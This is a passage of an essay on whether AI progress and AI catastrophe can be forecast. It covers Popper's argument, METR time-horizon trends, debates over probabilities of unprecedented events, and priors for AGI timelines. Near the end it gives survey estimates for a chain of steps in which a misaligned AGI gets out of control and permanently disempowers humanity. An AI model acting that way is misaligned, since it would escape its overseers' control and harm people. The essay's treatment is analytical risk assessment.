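Philosophers also disagree about how much of historicism the argument defeats. Hudelson (1980), whose criticism the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that Popper never ruled out laws of social development. McDonough thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but not Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive grasp of how civilisations decline. That exception helps AI forecasters little, because they want to be believed on the basis of evidence.

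### Laws and trends

Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses Popper's argument to criticize longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is one of the most important things people can do. Many longtermists prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe.

Masrani's main point is that trends, unlike laws, hold only as long as the conditions behind them. The law of gravity applies everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. But a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Masrani thinks *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that forecast mass famines, mistakenly treated population growth as a law. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is also a trend despite its name.

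Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that Popper's argument would also count against planning for climate change. The climate in 2100 will depend partly on how good batteries, renewable energy and carbon capture become, and these are the sort of inventions Popper says nobody can predict. Yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing about the climate. Daniel thinks dangerous AI may be harder to predict than the climate, but only by degree. If conditional predictions are good enough for climate policy, he sees no reason why they shouldn't be good enough for people who worry about AI.

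Masrani replies that climate science rests on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, and asks what the corresponding laws are for AI. He is right that the two differ. We can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but we have no similar way to estimate how much computing power an AI system needs to run a company. AI researchers speak of "scaling laws", which relate the size and training of a language model to how well it predicts text. But these are curves fitted to past models, and in Popper's terms they are trends unless somebody can explain why they must hold.

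However, a climate forecast depends on how much people will emit as well as on physics. Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences. As Masrani might expect, the physics was more accurate than the guesses about society, but most of the projections were accurate even with those guesses included.

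Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also held that the Popperian critique goes too far. He discussed which kinds of prediction are possible and in what sense evidence could refute claims about the long-run future.

Masrani accepts some extrapolation but objects to extending trends arbitrarily far, and he says his target is long-term prediction about the human species. Yet he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. If he means that nobody can justifiably assert it, then by the same argument nobody can justifiably assert that we *won't* have AGI in that time. If he means that it is probably false, he needs a reason other than Popper's argument.

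### The case against *AI 2027*

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, has extended Popper's view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. Some of his followers say that the *AI 2027* scenario is prophecy. They argue that Darwin and Einstein invented their theories rather than extracting them from data. They say nobody can predict when someone will next do this, and that a statistical model of the process only makes the prophecy look scientific.

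They also think the scenario's writers can't defend it by saying they may have got only the date wrong, because that assumes the event will happen. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores the possibility that it never happens, but not of forecasters who ask separately whether and when it will happen, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

Deutsch's followers also claim that AGI will need a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people create explanations, and that making today's language models larger will never produce AGI. They may be right, but this is a forecast about which discoveries AGI requires, and it doesn't follow from Popper's argument. Engineers built machines that write fluent prose without first working out how humans do it, which is some evidence against the general idea that people have to understand an ability before they can build it.

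Some of them also predict that AI won't cause long-term unemployment, and that the future will probably be richer and safer but still recognisably human. *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* similarly complains that Deutsch warned in a talk against detailed predictions that depend on present ideas, then seemed to make some about future technology. Such optimism has the same problem as Cowen's did in 2023.

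### Can we know when without knowing how?

Masrani quotes an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre of why nobody can predict an invention. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the hub and the spokes. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it later.

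This shows that people can't predict the *idea* of the wheel without already having it. They might still have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them. According to Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. Most AI forecasts also predict what AI will be able to do without specifying how it will work. The AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher, for example, doesn't explain how to build one.

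Predicting when a capability will arrive is harder, though people can sometimes predict when a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. Someone who does the same newspaper's crossword every morning may be right to think that she will finish today's within half an hour, even though she doesn't yet know any of the answers. She can base that estimate on the hundreds of similar crosswords she has done, but forecasters have no comparable record for AGI.

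The history of nuclear power is less encouraging, because people who knew the subject very well have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of this and thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. Physicists have known for decades what a fusion power station should do, but they have repeatedly expected to have one sooner than was possible.

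Timing is easier to estimate when progress comes from many small improvements than when it depends on one missing idea. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Nobody in 2012 could have listed those methods, but their combined effect was regular enough to measure, although a single big idea could still change the rate. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

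So Popper's argument is stronger against a forecast of AGI if AGI depends on one unknown idea, as Deutsch's followers think, than if it depends on many small improvements. People who study AI disagree about which is the case, and Popper's argument can't settle it.

### Is a probability a prediction?

Forecasters might also reply that they only give a probability, such as 30%, that AGI will arrive by some date, whereas Popper's prophecies take the form "Y will happen". The proof doesn't rule out giving probabilities. A computer that can't work out what number it will print at noon could still give a 50% chance that the number will be even.

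Popper accepted that single events can have probabilities. Maynard Smith explains that on Popper's "propensity" theory, a penny's one-half propensity to land heads is a property of the penny, just like its mass. People can test this by tossing the penny repeatedly, but they can't rerun the 2020s to test a probability about AI. Popper also rejected the view, held by most AI forecasters, that probabilities are degrees of belief. Deutsch rejects it too, and his interview with Walker is titled *Against Bayesianism*, after the school of thought that treats rational belief as a matter of probability.

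Masrani expects longtermists to reply that they are calculating expected values, which weight the value of each outcome by its probability. He thinks this lets them keep making prophecies while denying that they do. That can happen, because someone who has no idea whether AGI is coming can still write down 3% or 30%, and the number makes the guess look more informed than it is. But a weather forecaster could also make up a probability without looking at any data. This is a reason to ask how forecasters reached their numbers, but it doesn't show that all such numbers are worthless.

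### One trend put to the test

Trends can break, but METR publishes a data series that lets us test, over one year, how badly forecasts based on trends fail. The series tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. METR measures that length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours. It times skilled people doing them and has an AI model attempt each one several times. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. If a model completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is one hour.

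METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. If the trend had continued from there, the time horizon *t* months later would have been 60 × 2^(*t*/7) minutes. After twelve months that is 197 minutes, or a little over three hours. METR's measurements were much higher:

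| Model | Release | Horizon if the trend had continued | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours |

METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*, and added more long ones. That doesn't explain the gap, because the 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the three later measurements all come from the revised set. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction, but even if both were 20% lower, they would still be well above the trend.

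The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Before the correction, METR estimated it at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do most of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show its limit. But even the bottom of the interval was nearly twice the 3.3 hours the trend implied.

This supports Popper's side in one respect. The seven-month doubling was a trend, not a law, and it failed within a year. At that rate, models would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, so the forecast was wrong by about 13 months. New knowledge may well explain the error. From late 2024, AI companies released models trained to reason at length before answering, which probably helped with long tasks. Someone extending the trend in 2023 could not have accounted for this.

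But someone who refused to extrapolate and assumed that models would stay at 60 minutes would have been wrong by a factor of 12, while the trend was wrong by a factor of less than four. A forecaster could also have done better using what METR published at the time, because METR wrote in its 2025 paper that progress might have sped up in 2024. A doubling time of four months, which several groups have since estimated, would have given eight hours for February 2026. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting point. In METR's January 2026 figures, it was about 196 days for all the data since 2019 but 89 days for the data since 2024.

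Masrani warns that trends stop, and his examples are of people who expected too much change, but this trend broke by speeding up. Distrusting extrapolation is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes on both sides, but no reason to assume that AI will progress more slowly than the trend suggests.

One series over one year is limited evidence. People pay attention to METR's trend partly because it has kept going, and they have forgotten many trends that didn't. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and usually automatic scoring, so a model with a 12-hour time horizon can't necessarily replace a programmer for 12 hours. Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, we wouldn't know how AI will affect employment or whether it will be dangerous.

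METR can no longer say with much confidence whether the trend is continuing. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also warned that its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol weren't robust. Popper wanted predictions that evidence could prove wrong. A forecast that AI will have a time horizon of a month by some date can meet that standard only if someone builds tasks long enough to test it.

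## Can an event that has never happened have a probability?

METR can test forecasts of time horizons because it measures one AI model after another. Nobody can do the same for human extinction, which can happen only once and would leave no one to record it. Some people conclude that a statement such as "there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone" is meaningless, or at least worthless. Whether they are right depends partly on what a probability is.

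### Frequencies and credences

On the frequency view, a probability is a share of cases in a long series. A light bulb has a 3% chance of failing within a year if about 3 in 100 bulbs of its kind do. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who defended this view in the 1920s, held that it is meaningless to talk about the probability that one particular person will die next year, and that we can only talk about the death rate in some large group. That standard rules out assigning a probability to extinction from AI, but also to a Republican victory in the next presidential election.

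A credence, by contrast, can apply to a single event. The fact that humanity has never gone extinct doesn't refute people who publish their credence in an AI catastrophe, because they don't claim to be reporting how often extinctions have happened.

Even people who base probabilities on counting can sometimes assign one to an event that has never happened. A well-shuffled pack of 52 cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before, yet anyone can calculate the chance of that order, because they know the number of cards and that shuffling makes every order equally likely. So whether an event has happened before matters less than whether people know enough to work out its probability.

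### What the betting argument proves

If credences are only personal opinions, it isn't obvious why they should obey the rules of probability. To explain why, the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the statistician Bruno de Finetti soon afterwards treated a credence as the price at which a person would bet.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AGI will exist by 2035 and an 80% chance that it won't. They will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AGI exists by then, and 80 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they spend $1.10 to get $1 back and lose 10 cents whatever happens. If their probabilities were 30% and 60%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for 90 cents and collect $1, so they would again lose 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If their probabilities were 30% and 70%, the bookmaker couldn't construct one.

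According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, and philosophers have argued ever since about what he meant it to show. Many read it as exposing an inconsistency, because the person in the example has put two different prices on the same thing. It can't mainly be a warning about losing money, since people can refuse to bet, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

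The argument therefore shows that credences should be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, but not that they are accurate. Someone who gives extinction a 99% chance and survival 1% is coherent, and so is someone who gives the reverse.

Coherence is still a useful test. Suppose a man puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. He also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off America's electricity for a day, and says that after such an attack he would raise his estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers conflict, because the chance of the attack followed by extinction is 1% × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his figure for extinction by any route. He has to change at least one of the three, and he might never have noticed the conflict if he had only used words like "negligible" and "unlikely".

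### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Probabilities can be coherent and still be guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that every published probability of extinction from AI is a guess. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by appeal to personal judgement, and that none of these works in this case.

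Induction means estimating from past cases. Insurers do this when they look up how often drivers similar to a customer have had accidents. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to forecast this way because fewer past cases resemble them, and extinction from AI is harder still. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

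Deduction means working out an event's probability from a theory of how it happens. Asteroids are the exception among extinction risks because scientists have both a theory and data. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones occur. They can use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have assumed that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the asteroid models, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

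Without a physical theory, even a lot of data may not help. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover attacks with up to a few thousand deaths and the curve would have to hold for attacks millions of times larger. If the curve bent slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

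That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is that the numbers vary widely. In the XPT, the 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The reasons participants wrote down were mostly speculation anyone might offer, without quantitative models.

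The way someone asks the question can matter even more. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which titotal quotes, the median answer among college graduates was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute told respondents from the same group that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", their median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Trained forecasters might be less easily swayed than these members of the public, but the result shows that a probability someone gives when asked may have little basis.

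Narayanan and Kapoor add that we can't use track records to decide which forecasters to trust, because habitually exaggerating very small risks hardly affects a forecaster's score. And they argue that governments owe the public a justification for costly policies. But they don't claim that one-off events can't have probabilities. They call their objection empirical and accept that in theory it could stop being true, though they don't expect that soon. They also accept forecasts of AI's benchmark scores and economic effects, which are less rare and have closer precedents.

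### The replies

Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events shortly before, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. He argues, among other things, that numbers are clearer than words, as the Bay of Pigs misunderstanding also suggests. For example, people are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050, but a space agency should treat the two possibilities differently.

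Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help the public much. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. But that example supports Alexander at least as well, because if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have known that she put the chance as high as 15%.

Alexander's better argument uses the example of Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record. Suppose they give a 17% chance that Congress will impeach a president. An oil trader who relies on their numbers will do better over many such questions than one who picks numbers at random, and the team will raise or lower the 17% sensibly as news comes in. Alexander thinks a number with these properties deserves to be called the chance of the event, though he is willing to call it a "shmrobability"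 if philosophers object.

This is a good reply to the claim that one-off events can't have probabilities. But Alexander then gives his own "shmrobability" of 20% that AI will destroy humanity by 2100, and asks readers to treat it the same way. Samotsvety's forecasts of political events deserve that treatment because people could check a great many of them. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so Alexander can't support his 20% that way. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly, but argues that a number is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. That may be so, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is about how much weight a government should give that opinion.

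Other forecasters reply that events without close precedents are often the most important ones to forecast. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. A forecast should change when the evidence does, but Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the XPT because repeating it today might give different numbers. The Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that little evidence of that kind exists for extinction from AI, so new estimates might change for worse reasons, such as who took part or how the organisers worded the question.

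The essay may also be inconsistent. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about how the probability of extinction would change. A reader commented below the essay that uncertainty should make them less sure of this claim too. They promise to argue for it elsewhere and may have good reasons, but they would then be relying on judgement about an unprecedented event, as the forecasters do.

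### Every forecast needs a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no forecast has a single correct reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains why this is hard to avoid. Imagine a 60-year-old woman who wants to know her chance of having a heart attack in the next ten years. Suppose 6% of women her age have one, but 12% of those who smoke do and 3% of those who run regularly do. She smokes and runs. Her doctor could look for women who do both, but might find only a handful. If the doctor keeps adding facts about her, the class will eventually contain only her.

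This problem remains even if the doctor calls the number a credence, though people usually see it as a problem for the frequency view. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, points out that in medicine the doctor still has to decide which facts to base the credence on. Allowing any coherent credence, as de Finetti did, avoids the problem but gives the woman no reason to care what her doctor's number is. Hájek argues that every account of probability either has a reference class problem or fails to explain why probabilities should guide us. He suggests that all probabilities are conditional, so the woman's is 12% given that she smokes and 3% given that she runs. He admits that this doesn't tell her which one to act on.

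Forecasts of car accidents, heart attacks and extinction all have the same problem, but it matters more for some than for others. One measure is how far the estimate moves when someone swaps one reasonable reference class for another. The insurer's estimate moves by about a fifth. The woman's moves by a factor of four, though her doctor can advise her to stop smoking in any case. For AI, the estimate can move from about 0% to about 100%, as it did when Alexander switched from past inventions to successor species.

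A difference of degree can be enough to support the sceptic's case. A bridge that can carry 40 tonnes differs only in degree from one that can carry 40 kilograms. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that if reasonable methods give answers that differ a hundredfold, nobody should choose between two policies because one forecaster has said 3% and another 1%.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also write that no forecaster's hunch about extinction is more credible than anyone else's, and a difference of degree doesn't establish that. A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a trillion would need very good reasons to think that AI can't get out of control or that people would survive if it did, and one who puts it at 99.9% would need equally good reasons to think that nothing will prevent disaster. If we lack a record and a theory, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, then we lack both sets of reasons, and we should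 trust either extreme less than the estimates in between. That rules out a few estimates but leaves a very wide range.

### A range instead of a number

One response is to give only a range of probabilities. Keynes wrote in 1921 that we can't put a number on the probability of some arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. Philosophers and statisticians have since developed this idea as imprecise probability, in which a person has a range of credences rather than a single one.

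An experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961 shows why this might be reasonable. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and you may bet on its colour:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Winning marbles out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 30 |
| B | blue | 0 to 60 |
| C | red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
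| D | blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C, but no single set of credences can justify both choices. If you think red is more likely than blue, you must expect fewer than 30 blue marbles and more than 30 yellow ones. You should then expect C to win on more than 60 marbles, which makes it better than D. People who choose A and D seem to be avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know. Imprecise probabilities let them describe their position honestly, with one third for red and anything from zero to two thirds for blue.

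The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that many experiments have found this pattern, though some have found it less often than psychologists had assumed. Another explanation is that people suspect the person offering the bet has filled the urn to make them more likely to lose. That suspicion would make their choices sensible even with ordinary probabilities.

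The encyclopedia suggests thinking of a range as a committee whose members each have one exact credence that fits the evidence. You believe only what all of them agree on. If your range for extinction from AI is 1% to 20%, you think extinction is more likely than a one-in-a-thousand event and less likely than a coin landing heads. You take no view on whether it is more or less likely than rolling a double six, which has a chance of about 3%. You also don't claim that the answer is probably near the middle of the range.

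Such a range can guide some decisions. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% to 20% chance that an AI failure will shut its factory this year, and an insurer offers a policy that would pay $100,000 if that happens. The policy's average payout would be between $1,000 and $20,000, so by that measure the company should buy it at $500 and refuse it at $30,000. At $8,000, the range can't settle the matter, because some probabilities within it favor buying and others don't.

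A range can also show how much evidence someone has. A 50% credence that a coin will land heads might come from a hundred tosses or from knowing nothing about the coin. Alexander doesn't mind this, since anyone can ask how much evidence lies behind the number. Defenders of exact credences add that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. If you start by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, a single head raises your credence in another head from 50% to 67%. If you have already seen 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head raises it only to 50.5%. A forecaster who gives one number for AI risk could also say how far a particular finding would move it.

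### What goes wrong with ranges

The most puzzling objection is called dilation. The philosopher Roger White imagines a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. She writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. You then see that the claim landed face up, which means the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Your credence in the claim covered the whole range from 0 to 100%, so your credence in heads must now cover that range too. The same would have happened if the denial had landed face up, so you knew in advance that looking would make you more uncertain.

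Defenders reply that each committee member has reasoned correctly. A member who thought the claim likely now thinks heads likely, and one who thought it unlikely now thinks heads unlikely. That explains the result, but it is still odd that someone should expect to lose a sound estimate of 50% by looking at a coin.

A more serious problem for AI forecasts is that someone who says the probability of a catastrophe "could be anything", and literally means 0 to 100%, can never learn from evidence. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely to turn up if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. That evidence raises a probability of 1% to 9% and a probability of 20% to 71%, so a range of 1% to 20% becomes a range of 9% to 71%. But a probability of 0% or 100% stays the same, and the probabilities in between still fill the whole range, so a range of 0 to 100% is unchanged by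 any amount of evidence.

Ranges can also leave people unable to decide. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin whose bias you don't know. The first wins $15 on tails and loses $10 on heads, while the second does the opposite. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if your credence in heads runs from 0 to 100%, each bet might be worth anything from −$10 to $15, so you seem free to refuse one and then the other, giving up the certain $5. Elga concluded that credences should be exact. Jake Chandler replied that Elga hadn't shown that his principle favours only exact credences, and that some versions of imprecise probability satisfy a slightly weaker principle. Elga has since accepted that at least one rule for deciding with ranges would forbid refusing both bets.

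Finally, someone has to choose the ends of the range. If it is arbitrary to say 5%, it may be just as arbitrary to say 1% and 20%. If the company's lower figure were 0.4% instead of 1%, the policy might be worth only $400, and the company could no longer conclude from the range that it should buy the policy for $500. For many questions, common sense sets some limits. titotal points out that someone who doesn't know Tanzania's population can still be sure that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion. But common sense sets no such lower limit on a very small probability. Given the survey in which the answer changed from 2% to 1 in 30 million, it is hard to be confident that the range should start at 1%.

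A range is better than a single number at showing how little someone knows, but choosing the range requires the same judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

### Arguing across different levels of doubt

People who disagree about how far to trust such judgement often struggle to discuss anything else. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this spoils many conversations about AI (*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, 2023). Some people, he says, report what their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust for Knightian uncertainty, by which he means flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify.

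Suppose someone says she is 90% sure AI will kill everyone. Her listener thinks she is claiming that her model has less than a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and replies that nobody can see the future that clearly. They then argue about the limits of prediction and never discuss her reasons for expecting disaster. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky.

He proposes that people make claims that listeners can examine however much they allow for unknown errors. The first speaker, for example, could say that she sees very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. Her listener can then ask which ways she has considered, whether he turns her claim into a credence of 10%, 50% or 90%. If she does give a number, she should say that it comes from her own model and that someone who trusts such models less would give a different one.

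Ngo thinks Knightian uncertainty can be estimated from the kind of support a model has, such as how long its owner has thought about the subject and how many of its predictions have come true. Suppose someone's model gives a 90% risk, but a listener thinks a model like that has a 60% chance of being useless. If he would put the risk at 5% without the model, he should now put it at 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5%, or 39%. If he would otherwise have said 50%, he should now say 66%. As a commenter on Ngo's post noted, doubting a frightening model is reassuring only if you have some other reason to think the risk is low.

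That other reason also needs checking, because modesty can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Knowing little about a subject doesn't justify any particular minimum probability. titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance of an enormous eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ngo comes close to the same mistake when he says that someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still report a credence of 10% to 30%.

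Ngo thinks the amount of Knightian uncertainty rarely affects what people should do, because they usually have nothing better to act on than their models. This seems too optimistic about policy. Whether a government should restrict AI development may well depend on whether the risk is 39% or 0.4%. His advice helps two people find out why they disagree, but it doesn't help them decide how much to trust a model.

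Another commenter asks those who appeal to Knightian uncertainty to explain exactly what prevents prediction in each case. In pinball, for example, small errors in measuring the ball's position grow with each bounce until the forecast is useless. For extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no record of past cases and no theory to base a forecast on. A forecaster can answer them by trying to supply either one.

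## How do forecasters estimate what cannot yet be tested?

The closest thing forecasters have to a record for AGI is a long run of failures to build it. Researchers have wanted to build thinking machines since at least 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, but they haven't built one that matches people at everything. Some forecasters calculate their estimates directly from those years of failure. Others try to develop the missing theory, or do without one by looking for early signs and combining many people's opinions.

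### Counting the years of failure

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely at the start. After *n* sunrises in a row, his rule of succession gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next one.

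The rule works for failures too. After *n* years without AGI, the chance of another year without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year also passes without AGI, the chance for the next year is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these chances together for *k* years, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The chance that AGI arrives within *k* years is therefore *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

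AI research was 70 years old in 2026, so the rule gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years. But someone could argue that the serious attempt only started in 2012, when deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, began to outperform other methods. After 14 years of failure, the chance is 10/25, or 40%. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 67%. People could therefore agree about everything AI can do and still get different estimates because they started counting in different years.

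Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, traces the problem to the rule's implicit assumption that success has a 50% chance in the first year. Nobody in 1956 had good reason to think AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year. A forecaster who restarts the count in 2012 makes the same assumption about that year and has fewer years of failure to correct it.

Davidson, who wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, replaced the 50% with a much lower figure. He considered other kinds of technology, such as ambitious but feasible ones that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If that chance is 1/*X*, the version of the rule he prefers gives *k*/(*n* + *k* + *X* − 1), which is Laplace's formula when *X* is 2. For the ten years from 2026, the results are:

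| Chance of AGI in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

In the lower rows, the estimate depends heavily on the first-year chance and hardly at all on the start date. That is some improvement, because a forecaster can at least compare a first-year chance with the history of other technologies. The first-year chance is still a judgement, and Davidson says that no other input affects his results as much.

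He also counted effort instead of years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use were both growing fast, so a year in the 2020s contains more attempts than one in the 1960s. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He combined these estimates, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

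Davidson's method also shows that 70 years without AGI are weak evidence against its arriving soon. Starting from a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year, a forecaster in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 3.2%. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next ten years is 2.6%. A sceptic who thinks AGI very unlikely in the next decade may be right, but past failures alone aren't enough to justify that view. To get a very low figure from the method, the sceptic would have had to expect in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries.

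One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method from the research group Epoch AI, called the method useless because no event clearly counts as the "first trial". A more serious limitation is how much evidence the method leaves out. Davidson asks us to imagine a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI. That person wouldn't know that AI can now write software. Davidson meant his 8% as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, and a great deal of it has appeared since 2021.

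### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can ask what would have to happen for an AI catastrophe to occur, instead of treating AI development as a series of identical attempts. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He estimated the chance of each step given the ones before it, multiplied them and got about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%.

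Alex Bates, a health economist, put a similar set of steps to 42 people for his essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He asked them to assume that somebody builds AGI and to consider only the danger that it gets out of control. Their average answers were:

| Step, given the ones above it | Chance |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than a misaligned but attractive kind | 72.8% |
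| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets an opportunity to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

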